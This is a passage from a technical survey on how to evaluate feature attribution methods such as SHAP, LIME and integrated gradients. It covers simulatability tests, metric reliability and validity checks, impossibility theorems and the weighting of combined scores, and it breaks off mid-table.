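The result depends on the student, which is the test's weakness. When students had to predict the highlighted words, DeepLIFT's average rank among ten conditions was 9.5 with one version of BERT and 2.0 with a larger version. Over all combinations of student and training approach, the rankings had an average Kendall coefficient of 0.52. Changing only settings such as the learning rate and layer size affected the rankings much less (0.95). Attention weights did well with almost every student, including one with no attention mechanism, so their success wasn't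 just a result of training students to copy attention.

Rankings of attribution methods by how much they helped students agreed only moderately with rankings by comprehensiveness and sufficiency (0.39). LIME came first on both metrics but helped several students very little. Pruthi and colleagues think LIME scores well on these metrics because it learns from sentences with missing words, much like those the metrics use.

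Thirty crowdworkers also tried the procedure. They saw 40 film reviews with explanations and then predicted the model's output for 20 new reviews. Their accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention weights and 75% with random words, although LIME and attention scored far higher on comprehensiveness than random words (0.32 and 0.28, against 0.04). None of the accuracy differences was statistically significant, but with ten people per group, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

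Large language models can stand in for people and read explanations without any training, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that they often predict a classifier's outputs without using the explanations much. On several datasets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifier predictions, a language model that knew only the task and the class names predicted more than 70% of the outputs. Always giving the true label would score 50%, so the language model must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding LIME attributions or other explanations produced small gains for three of the four language models tested and none for the fourth.

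Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. An explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon", beat every other concept-based explanation because it revealed what the hidden labels meant. Highlighted words could leak a class in the same way. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a leaking explanation as a control and using more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

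### Rebuilding the model from its attributions

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, object that a trained student's score mixes what the explanation contains with what the student can work out alone. Their test, which needs no trained student, turns the explanations into one curve per feature, adds the curves, and measures how well the sum reproduces the model's output on unseen data.

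SHAP gives a separate list of numbers for each case, so the curves have to be built from many cases. For each feature, Selbæk and Hammer sort the training cases by the feature's value, divide them into 20 groups of about equal size, and average the feature's attributions in each group. They join these averages with straight lines and shift the resulting curve cⱼ so that it averages zero. The rebuilt model is

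$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} c_j(x_j)$$

where p is the number of features and α₀ is a constant that makes the average of g match the average output of the model f. The score on unseen cases is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x^{(i)}) - g(x^{(i)})\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x^{(i)}) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

Here f̄ is the model's average output. A score of 1 means perfect reproduction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

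Take the three-feature model, f = max(0.6a, 0.3b) + 0.4c, with all eight inputs equally common and absent features set to zero. Leave-one-out gives a present feature a a score of 0.3 when b is also present and 0.6 when it isn't, so the curve for a rises by the average, 0.45. The other curves follow in the same way:

| Attribution | Rise for a | Rise for b | Rise for c | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
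| Leave-one-out | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.945 |
| Shapley | 0.525 | 0.225 | 0.4 | 0.917 |
| Add-one | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.834 |

Leave-one-out does best because its averages equal the model's partial dependence curves in this example. A partial dependence curve shows the model's average output when one feature is set to a given value in every case in the data and the other features are left unchanged. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of these curves is the closest approximation to the model among all sums of one-feature curves. The Shapley attribution would match leave-one-out here if absent features took values from the data instead of zero.

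#### What the test found

Selbæk and Hammer applied the test to 13 real tabular datasets and 9 synthetic designs, using random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. On the five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP scored slightly lower than partial dependence every time, by 0.005 on average. This fits the theory, because SHAP can only add estimation error to curves that are already the best possible.

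On the real datasets, whose features depend on one another, SHAP beat partial dependence in 12 of 13 cases. The table shows the average scores, along with the scores after multiplying each curve by a number fitted to the model's output. Accumulated local effects (ALE) builds its curves from small changes to cases that already have similar values of the feature.

| Curves | Partial dependence | ALE | SHAP | LIME |
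|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added without fitting | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.540 |
| Rescaled to fit the model | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.762 |

Rescaling shrinks SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead comes from the height of the curves rather than their shape. Partial dependence can combine values that never occur together, such as a small flat with ten bedrooms, and a model's output for such a case may be extreme. LIME's low score is also mainly a problem of scale, because its fitting procedure shrinks its coefficients.

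The averaging step could have favoured SHAP, because partial dependence doesn't need it. To check, Selbæk and Hammer built curves by averaging the model's outputs in the same groups, without attributions. After rescaling, these curves scored 0.781 on average, below every method in the table except LIME, so averaging alone doesn't explain SHAP's result.

Within a given model and dataset, the test's ranking of the four methods had a correlation of 0.45 with that of faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with that of infidelity. (The same paper also checks several metrics on deliberately damaged explanations.)

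#### When a low score is the model's fault

A sum of one-feature curves can't represent interactions. In the earlier example of two fair coins, suppose a model outputs 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. With absent coins filled in from the data, the Shapley value gives each coin 0.25 for a match and −0.25 for a mismatch. These scores are correct, but whether a coin lands heads or tails, it matches the other coin half of the time. Its scores therefore average zero for each side, and both curves are flat. The rebuilt model always predicts 0.5, and its R² is 0.

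Selbæk and Hammer report the score of the partial dependence curves as a reference. In the three-feature model it is 0.945, because no sum can reproduce the maximum. But this reference is an upper limit only when the features are independent. On the real data, 48% of the scores for the other three methods exceeded it. A low score on real data may therefore reflect a poor explanation, a model with strong interactions, or both, and the reference can't fully distinguish these causes.

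Predicting each new case from the total attributions of similar training cases, without the curves, does not test SHAP attributions. For each case, these attributions always add up to the model's output minus its average output, so dividing the same total differently among the features would give exactly the same predictions.

The sum of curves has an advantage over a trained student because its score can't change with a student's size or training. But it can use explanations only in limited ways, and LIME's rise from 0.540 to 0.762 after rescaling shows how much such limits affect the score. A student model can learn interactions, and it can handle text, where "the seventh word" means something different in every sentence. The sum of curves suits tables, where a column means the same thing in every row and people often read explanations one feature at a time.

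## Checking a metric before relying on it

A metric can fail by being unreliable or invalid. Reliability is how consistent its scores are, and validity is how well they measure what they are supposed to measure. A metric that counted the nonzero numbers in an attribution would be perfectly reliable, since repeating the count always gives the same answer, but it wouldn't measure faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues took this distinction from psychological testing, where researchers also measure things they can't observe directly.

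Researchers can test a metric's reliability by repeating the measurement, but to test its validity directly they would need to know the correct attribution. Tomsett and colleagues tried to make images for which they knew it, but this worked only with very simple models, and the results did not carry over to larger ones. Researchers usually rely instead on cases where they know part of the right answer, such as a deliberately damaged attribution.

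Validity also depends on what the metric is for, so it helps to write down what it computes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a metric by which inputs it compares, how it assesses the attribution on each comparison, and how it combines those assessments. Leave-one-out correlation, for example, compares the full input with copies that each lack one feature, so it is not a valid measure of the effect a feature has without the others, even if its scores are consistent.

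### Whether the ranking holds from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues asked whether a metric ranks attribution methods in the same order on every image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings from different images, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings are random, and negative if they disagree systematically. Suppose one image ranks three methods 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2. If we measure disagreement by the squared difference in rank, the average disagreement between the two ranks given to the same method is 2/3. The average between two ranks drawn at random from all six is 1.6, so alpha is 1 − (2/3)/1.6, or about 0.58. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

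Tomsett and colleagues used a small convolutional network that classified 86% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They compared four attribution methods: the absolute value of the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers and gives only positive scores. They added an edge detector, which ignores the network, as a control.

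They scored the maps on all 10,000 test images with three metrics. Two were AOPC with the most important pixels removed first, where a high value is good, and AOPC with the least important removed first, where a low value is good. The third correlated each pixel's score with the drop in output from removing that pixel alone, using 100 randomly chosen pixels. Each metric replaced removed pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours. The table gives alpha for each metric, with up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels removed for AOPC:

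| Metric | Mean colour, four methods | Random colours, four methods | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

These values are all far below 0.65, and removing fewer pixels mostly lowered alpha. Sampling error can't explain the low values, because the 99.9% confidence intervals extend only about 0.02 on either side. Adding the edge detector often raised alpha, because its rank was consistent across most images. An evaluator can therefore make a metric look more reliable by including an obviously bad method.

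Average scores can still be informative when alpha is low. With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals for the averages were very narrow, so the evaluator could be fairly sure which method scored better on average. But this average is a poor guide to which method will score better on the next image.

An accurate metric can still have a low alpha. In the small model max(0.6a, 0.3b) + 0.4c, the leave-one-out order had the best deletion score, while in 0.6ab + 0.4c it had the worst. If a network behaves like the first model on one photograph and like the second on another, even an error-free deletion score will reverse its ranking between them. Tomsett and colleagues' argument that a valid metric must be reliable holds for repeated measurements of the same thing, but different images may have different best attributions.

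### When a control without the model wins

The average scores showed a more serious problem. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best under both removal rules, and gradient times input scored worst. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best under the mean-colour rule, and SHAP scored best under the random-colour rule.

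An edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting over these with the mean colour removes little that the network uses. The edge detector therefore does well on this test without any information about the network. A test in which it beats every real method is a poor basis for choosing between those methods, although its maps aren't necessarily wrong, since networks do use edges.

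SHAP and gradient times input did worse than a random order on the same test. Both give negative scores, so the test first removed the pixels that supposedly counted against the predicted class. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its confidence could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or less, the methods with negative scores beat the random order. An evaluator who sees a strange ranking should therefore check whether it holds for both confident and uncertain predictions.

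### Whether metrics agree on which images are hard

Tomsett and colleagues also used Spearman's correlation, which replaces each set of scores with ranks and correlates the ranks. The correlation is 1 when two sets put the images in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They first compared attribution methods under one metric, to see whether an image that was hard for one method was also hard for the others. Without the edge detector, the average correlation was between 0.47 and 0.67 for AOPC with the most important pixels first, and between 0.13 and 0.18 for the single-pixel correlation.

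They then compared metrics, using the maps from one attribution method at a time:

| Metrics compared | Gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, most important first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, least important first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| AOPC, most and least important first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
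| AOPC, random and mean colours, most important first | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The paper concludes that the metrics don't measure the same thing. A low score is good when the least important pixels are removed first, and the paper doesn't mention reversing either score before correlating them, so a negative correlation should mean that the metrics agree. The negative values in the second row then show weak agreement, while the 0.77 for SHAP in the third row shows strong disagreement. A likely reason for the disagreement is that the network easily loses confidence on some images, whichever pixels are removed. Both scores would then partly measure how fragile the prediction is.

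These correlations compare images, so they don't directly show whether two metrics would choose the same attribution method. Tomsett and colleagues also present their results as an illustration from one network, and recommend that users repeat the checks on their own model and data. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested more metrics on eight datasets and also concluded that the metrics measure different things. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising alpha by changing how the network is trained, which helps only if the evaluator can change the model.

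### A metric can be consistent for the wrong reason

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) found much higher alphas with a different kind of metric. They joined four photographs into a mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and assumed that evidence for the target class lies in its own photographs. Precision is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the target-class photographs. Sensitivity is the positive attribution on the target-class photographs divided by the total absolute attribution on them.

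They compared integrated gradients, LRP, SHAP and B-cos, a network design that produces its own attributions. The values of alpha were:

| Mosaics | Precision, ResNet50 | Sensitivity, ResNet50 | Precision, VGG11 | Sensitivity, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Two similar dog breeds | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

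Reliability is therefore not always low. But Fresz and colleagues did not test AOPC or the single-pixel correlation, so their results only partly revise the earlier ones. Reliability also varied with the network and with how easily it could distinguish the classes.

The 0.98 consistency of the sensitivity ranking on the dog-breed mosaics is suspicious. Some methods, especially B-cos, give hardly any negative scores, and the imbalance between positive and negative scores was greatest on these mosaics. A method with no negative scores has a sensitivity of 1 wherever its positive scores fall. The ranking may therefore be consistent because it depends on how often each method gives negative scores, which has little to do with whether the method finds the right photograph.

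Fresz and colleagues also note that highlighting a single pixel could give an attribution map misleadingly high scores on their metrics. If that pixel lay in a photograph of the target class, precision would be perfect, but the map would be useless. Anyone can check for such cases with little effort before running an experiment.

### Damaging an attribution on purpose

A more direct test of validity is to damage an explanation by a known amount and see whether the metric gives it a worse score. Selbæk and Hammer did this with the curves they built from partial dependence, accumulated local effects, SHAP and LIME on 13 tabular datasets. They added random noise to each curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the spread of the curve's values. Separately, they shuffled each curve's values, which kept the sizes of the effects but assigned them to the wrong feature values.

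They applied six metrics, including their own score for how well the curves rebuild the model. Max-sensitivity measures the largest change in an attribution when the input changes slightly. Complexity and sparseness both measure how concentrated an attribution is on a few features. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each metric scored the intact explanation above the damaged one, where 50% is chance:

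| Metric | Shuffled | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 99.8% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Rebuilding the model | 99.5% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 34.7% | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 29.1% | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 28.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 32.4% |

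Infidelity detected noise but gave the shuffled explanation a better score than the intact one about two times in three. According to Selbæk and Hammer, this happened because infidelity mostly tests the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves. Another possible reason is that they computed infidelity with small random changes to the input. This tests an attribution against the gradient, while most of these explanations describe contributions. For example, suppose the model is f = 2x and x averages 0. At x = 0.5 the feature contributes 1 relative to the average, but this version of infidelity is lowest for a score of 2, the slope. A shuffled curve that happened to give 2 at that point would therefore get a better score than the correct one.

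The damaged explanation usually scored better on complexity and sparseness. Noise tends to inflate the attribution scores of a few features, which makes the attribution look more concentrated. This is a good reason not to add either metric to a faithfulness score or treat a simpler attribution as more accurate. It isn't a defect in the metrics, since neither is meant to measure faithfulness.

Max-sensitivity detects noise and shuffling because both make the attribution curves jump around as the input changes. Reversing the sign of every score would make an attribution completely wrong but leave max-sensitivity unchanged. Passing the test therefore shows only that a metric can detect the kinds of damage the test included, so an evaluator should try several kinds. Selbæk and Hammer also warn that damaging curves may favour metrics like theirs, which are computed directly from the curves. They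 found no statistically significant difference between their metric and faithfulness correlation (p = 0.37).

### Disturbing the model or the input

MetaQuantus, which Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced, applies a similar idea to the network's weights or the input. A small disturbance should hardly affect a good metric, while a drastic one should change its results. MetaQuantus checks both the scores themselves and the ranking of the attribution methods, and averages the four results:

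$$\text{MC} = \frac{S_{\text{small}} + R_{\text{small}} + S_{\text{drastic}} + R_{\text{drastic}}}{4}$$

S measures whether the scores behaved as they should, and R measures whether the ranking did. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A metric that always returned the same scores would, in principle, get 1 for the small disturbance and 0 for the drastic one, for an overall result of 0.5, so a result of 0.5 doesn't show that a metric is moderately good.

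This procedure is more useful for identifying bad metrics than for confirming that a metric is good. For example, ruining a network can make its attribution maps more diffuse, so a simplicity score may change sharply even though it doesn't measure faithfulness. Nobody knows exactly how much the result should change, which is also true of the weight-randomisation check on attribution methods.

### Comparing a score with the alternatives

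A raw score doesn't show whether another attribution could easily have done better. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) addresses this by reversing the attribution's ranking of features and subtracting the reversed version's score from the original score. The difference, called the quality gap estimate, averages zero over all possible rankings, so a positive value suggests that the attribution is better than average for that input.

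Applying this to the insertion area gives insertion minus deletion, the combined score that Blücher and colleagues use. The new method is more general because it also works with other metrics, such as those that compare a map with an object's location.

The gap doesn't always preserve the original ranking. The two worst insertion orders in the small model are b, c, a (0.500) and b, a, c (0.467), but their gaps are −0.200 and −0.167, so their ranks swap. Eiras-Franco and colleagues checked every order of the features on two small tabular datasets, more than 3.6 million orders for the larger dataset. The Kendall coefficient between the original scores and the gaps was 0.70 on one and 0.74 on the other. Subtracting the average score of random attributions instead did as well only when the average used more than six random samples.

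That comparison understates how well random controls can work. Comparing every attribution for an input with the same random controls subtracts the same number from each score, so the ranking can't change. The random controls in the experiment must therefore have varied from one attribution to the next. Someone comparing ten methods can score ten shared random controls with the same amount of computation as ten reversed attributions, and also learn how widely random scores vary.

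Compared with subtracting one random control, the gap improved the MetaQuantus result for the insertion-type score from 0.58 to 0.80 on small pictures of clothing and from 0.63 to 0.85 on ImageNet. It made little difference to two metrics based on object location or to faithfulness correlation. Eiras-Franco and colleagues describe faithfulness correlation as unstable, often giving very different results when rerun on the same input. That metric also did best on the damaged explanations, so a metric can be valid on average and still too noisy to judge one attribution.

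### A working routine

These results suggest the following routine for anyone about to use a metric:

1. Score random attributions and a control that ignores the model, such as an edge detector, alongside the real methods.
2. Damage one of the attributions with noise, shuffling and reversed signs, and check that its score gets worse.
3. Repeat the test with several random seeds if the metric, the removal rule or the attribution method uses random numbers.
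4. Compare methods input by input, and test whether the average difference could be due to chance.
5. Report an interval for that difference, based on how much it varies between inputs.

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, carried out several of these steps. The network being explained forecasts grocery sales for the next 16 days from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. Kechyn drew 30 series at random from 174,685, removed input positions in order of attribution, and compared the change in the forecast with the change from removing them in random order. The average gap was 0.217 for deletion (p = 0.00003) and 0.271 for the corresponding insertion test (p = 0.003).

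Kechyn repeated the evaluation with five seeds, which changed the background data used to compute the SHAP attributions. The deletion gap stayed between 0.216 and 0.263. This range understates the uncertainty, because the gap varied between series with a standard deviation of 0.24. That implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.31 for the average gap. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the attributions for nearly one series in five would do no better than the random order on deletion. Kechyn therefore claims that the attributions are faithful across the population of series, but not equally faithful for each one.

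However, beating a random order is an easy test. An attribution that simply ranked the most recent days first, or the days with the highest sales, might also pass, and the study reports no comparison with such rankings. The study also proposes a new method that divides a forecast among a few groups, such as trend and promotions, but the test ranked individual positions. Since those rankings depended on SHAP's background data, they seem to come from SHAP, which the study uses for individual positions. If so, the result is evidence about those SHAP attributions, but provides little evidence about the grouped ones.

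Thirty series were enough to detect a large gap, but distinguishing two reasonable methods takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference d at the usual 5% threshold, the number of inputs needed is roughly

$$n \approx 7.8\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two methods on the same input. With s = 0.24 and d = 0.05, that is about 180 series. Pairing the scores usually makes s smaller. If one method scores 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 on three inputs and another scores 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85, the scores vary widely but the difference is always 0.05.

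The unit being counted also has to match the claim. Selbæk and Hammer ran 20 train-test splits and four kinds of model on each dataset, but counted each dataset only once because its runs share most of their data. Over the 13 datasets, the difference in score between partial dependence and accumulated local effects was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.78). Across repeated splits, the same difference looks real because the intervals for the average scores barely overlap (0.695 to 0.709 for partial dependence and 0.706 to 0.720 for accumulated local effects).

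They also corrected for making six comparisons between four methods, which raised the p-value for SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.005 to 0.019. Studies that try several metrics, removal rules and models make many more comparisons, so we should expect a few apparently significant wins even if the methods are equally good.

A general claim about a method should also hold for more than one trained model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats its tests on different models that perform about equally well. On California housing data, SHAP's rank-based faithfulness score ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 across the models, while random attributions scored about 0. If two methods differed by 0.05 on one of those models, that difference would be smaller than the 0.08 by which SHAP's score varied between models.

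## Whether several scores can be reduced to one

Metrics may favour different attribution methods even after an evaluator has checked each one. Choosing one standard metric or averaging the scores would produce a single ranking, but that ranking may mean little if the metrics measure different things.

### The case for a single measure

A shared measure would let researchers build on one another's results. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 18 earlier evaluations of attribution methods for images. The evaluations covered different methods, used different metrics and sometimes contradicted one another, for example about Grad-CAM. One number per method would also allow a public leaderboard, and authors could no longer pick the metric on which their own method happens to do best. (A public score also gives developers a target to optimise,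 which causes problems of its own.)

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) put datasets, trained models, six attribution methods and eleven metrics into one library, so researchers can run a comparison with a few lines of code. This removes many accidental differences between studies. But the library still produces separate scores for faithfulness, stability and fairness, so standardising the tests doesn't require combining their scores into one.

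*DeepFaith* (2025) goes further by writing ten faithfulness metrics in a common mathematical form and deriving a single objective from them, which is meant to stand in for the missing ground truth. This would make sense if the metrics were ten imperfect measurements of one quantity, because combining them would partly cancel their errors, as averaging the readings of three thermometers does. But if they measure different quantities, the combined score would not describe any of them, just as the average of a temperature and a pressure describes neither, even if both readings are accurate and on the same scale.

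### What the large comparisons found

Gevaert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to eight image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. They list 17 attribution methods, although they give the number as 14 in the text. Most pairs of different metrics had low correlations. Correlations between versions of the same metric with different removal rules were much higher, between 0.54 and 0.92 on ImageNet, so they recommend choosing one suitable rule instead of running many. They also consider it largely redundant to run a metric both ways, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first.

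However, these correlations, like those of Tomsett and colleagues, compare images, not attribution methods. Reversing the order of removal can change which method ranks first, so this evidence doesn't justify dropping one of the orders when comparing methods.

The methods' average performance is more direct evidence. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, did better than DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on some metrics and worse on others. The ranking of two methods can also change between datasets. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over several starting inputs, which takes much more computation. On ImageNet, it beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of images for most metrics, but on handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost every metric.

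The larger LATEC benchmark, by Klein and colleagues, covers 17 attribution methods, 20 metrics and nine datasets (three each of images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds), with three model architectures for each type of data. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure complexity. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics of the same property gave it more similar ranks than chance would. On images, the ranks were usually more similar than chance for Kernel SHAP, DeepSHAP and expected gradients (which averages integrated gradients over many starting inputs), but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM.

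Rankings mostly carried over between datasets and architectures within one type of data, but not from one type to another. LIME's average faithfulness rank was about 15 out of 17 on images and 5 out of 14 on point clouds. This seems to conflict with the results of Gevaert and colleagues, but their datasets ranged from tiny images of digits to large photographs, and they saw fewer differences among the three datasets of large photographs. A published ranking is therefore more useful to someone whose data and models resemble those in the study.

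Metrics can agree and still be wrong. LATEC's three complexity metrics almost always agreed, but they gave Grad-CAM's smooth, compact regions higher complexity scores than scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues point out that all three treat each pixel separately and don't account for whether neighbouring pixels form a region. This shared weakness may explain why the metrics agree.

*DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, found a more mixed pattern. Rankings by AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and two other faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with this group, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Two other metrics, one of which appears to be infidelity, did not correlate with the rest. Scores on these two also did not differ significantly between attribution methods, so the lack of correlation may reflect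 noise rather than a meaningful property that the other metrics miss.

The correlation between two metrics can also depend on whether researchers pool results across datasets and models. Selbæk and Hammer found a correlation of 0.45 between faithfulness correlation and their own score within a single dataset and model. It rises to 0.63, apparently when all results are pooled. Pooling can raise a correlation because on some datasets every method scores well on both metrics. A user choosing a method for one model needs the lower figure.

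### What the impossibility results rule out

Better metrics might eventually agree more closely, but there is a theoretical limit to how far they can. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) treats many attribution methods as ways to approximate a model with a simpler one in a neighbourhood of the input. The neighbourhood specifies which altered inputs count and how much. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem is that no explanation can be best in every neighbourhood.

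A short argument shows why. Let f be the model and G the set of allowed approximations, such as a constant plus one coefficient per feature. Define

$$d = \min_{g\in G}\;\max_x\; |f(x)-g(x)|$$

Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any approximation in the set G can achieve. If d is above zero, any approximation a method returns has an error of at least d on some input. A neighbourhood concentrated on that input will make the approximation look poor, while another member of G may fit that neighbourhood perfectly.

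For the three-feature model, f = max(0.6a, 0.3b) + 0.4c, d is 0.075. The leave-one-out and add-one fits each have a worst-case error of 0.3. The Shapley scores with a constant of 0.075 are off by 0.075 on all eight inputs. The Shapley attribution is therefore the best answer for someone who wants the smallest worst-case error over those eight inputs. The theorem only rules out an attribution that is best for every choice of inputs.

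The theorem also has conditions. If the model is itself a weighted sum, d is zero and one approximation is right everywhere. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* also lists methods that don't fit its framework, including Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods satisfying the completeness and linearity axioms, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The result holds if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks. It covers tasks such as describing the model near an input, identifying spurious features and finding out what a person should change to get a different decision.

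A complete attribution method can give a feature the same score in two models that respond in opposite directions to a small increase in that feature. For example, let f(x) = x and h(x) = 4x − 3x². Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method that compares those two points gives x a score of 1 in both models. But if x rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and h falls to 0.77. Suppose someone sees only the score and must say whether a small increase in x would raise the output. If they answer yes with probability p, they are right with probability p for f and 1 − p for h. If the two models are equally likely, they are right half the time, whatever p is.

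Adding features doesn't necessarily help. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, linearity lets a method explain each function on its own. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed starting input then give each feature only the total change in its function, which doesn't determine whether the function rises or falls near the input. The richness condition matters because it allows curves such as h. If the model had to be linear, dividing the score by the change in x would give the slope.

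Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear attributions can fail at certain inferences, but not how often they do on trained networks. Sarpong and Commey cite this work as evidence that disagreement between attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable, which is a broader claim than the stated result. To avoid these failures, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the task and evaluating the model repeatedly. In the one-feature example, running the model once at x = 1.1 is enough to answer the question that couldn't be answered from the attribution.

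*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds a conflict between faithfulness to the current model and stability under retraining, which people might want to combine in one score. Suppose two features are almost identical and training can produce two equally accurate models, each using a different one. A faithful ranking will put a different feature first when retraining produces the other model, so it isn't stable. Averaging attributions over many trained models makes the ranking stable, but the two features then tie. An evaluator who adds a stability score to a faithfulness score would partly penalise attributions for reflecting a real change in the model.

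### When the task is fixed

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It argues that these metrics measure different quantities, rather than one quantity with different errors, because an attribution doesn't specify a claim about the model and each metric tests a different one. If that is right, averaging their scores is more like averaging a temperature with a pressure than averaging two temperatures, and the intended use of the explanation has to determine which claim to test.

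The paper's example is a refused loan, for which US law requires the lender to state the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors, calculating each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved applicant, and naming the factors with the highest values. The purpose of the lender's notice helps determine which approved applicant to use. The notice should explain why this person was refused instead of approved and where the application fell short, so someone just above the approval threshold is a better comparison than an outstanding applicant. The researchers' procedure allows that choice, but their illustration uses a stronger profile.

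Factors that interact are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Past late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Leave-one-out gives the interacting factors 4 each, so the notice lists those two instead.

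Now fix the task as helping the applicant reduce the score by correcting two factors. There are only six possible pairs, so the lender can simply try them all:

| Factors named | Chosen by | Reduction if both are corrected | Reduction from the better one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, enquiries | Shapley values | 5.5 | 3 |
| Credit history, credit use | Leave-one-out | 4 | 4 |
| Credit history, late payments | Trying all pairs | 7 | 4 |

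Naming credit use instead of credit history in the last row works equally well. Both attribution methods miss the best pair, because Shapley values split the joint effect and leave-one-out counts it twice. This supports the advice to evaluate the model directly once the task is clear. But the law does not require a notice to name the most useful pair. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* concludes that the legal setting favours a reference near the approval threshold but does not settle how to treat interactions.

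### How the weights choose the winner

Many benchmarks still need to summarise their results. According to Klein and colleagues, the usual practice, which they also find in the 2023 benchmark M4, is to take a few metrics and average their normalised scores. The simplest version combines the deletion and insertion areas, with deletion reversed so that higher is better for both:

$$\text{Score} = w\,(1-\text{deletion}) + (1-w)\,\text{insertion}$$

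Here w is the weight given to deletion, between 0 and 1. In the three-feature model, leave-one-out has a deletion area of 0.467 and an insertion area of 0.633. The Shapley attribution has areas of 0.500 and 0.700. Their scores are therefore 0.633 − 0.1w and 0.700 − 0.2w, and leave-one-out wins only if w is greater than 2/3:

| Weight on deletion | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
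| 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.600 | Shapley |
| 0.67 | 0.567 | 0.567 | Tie |
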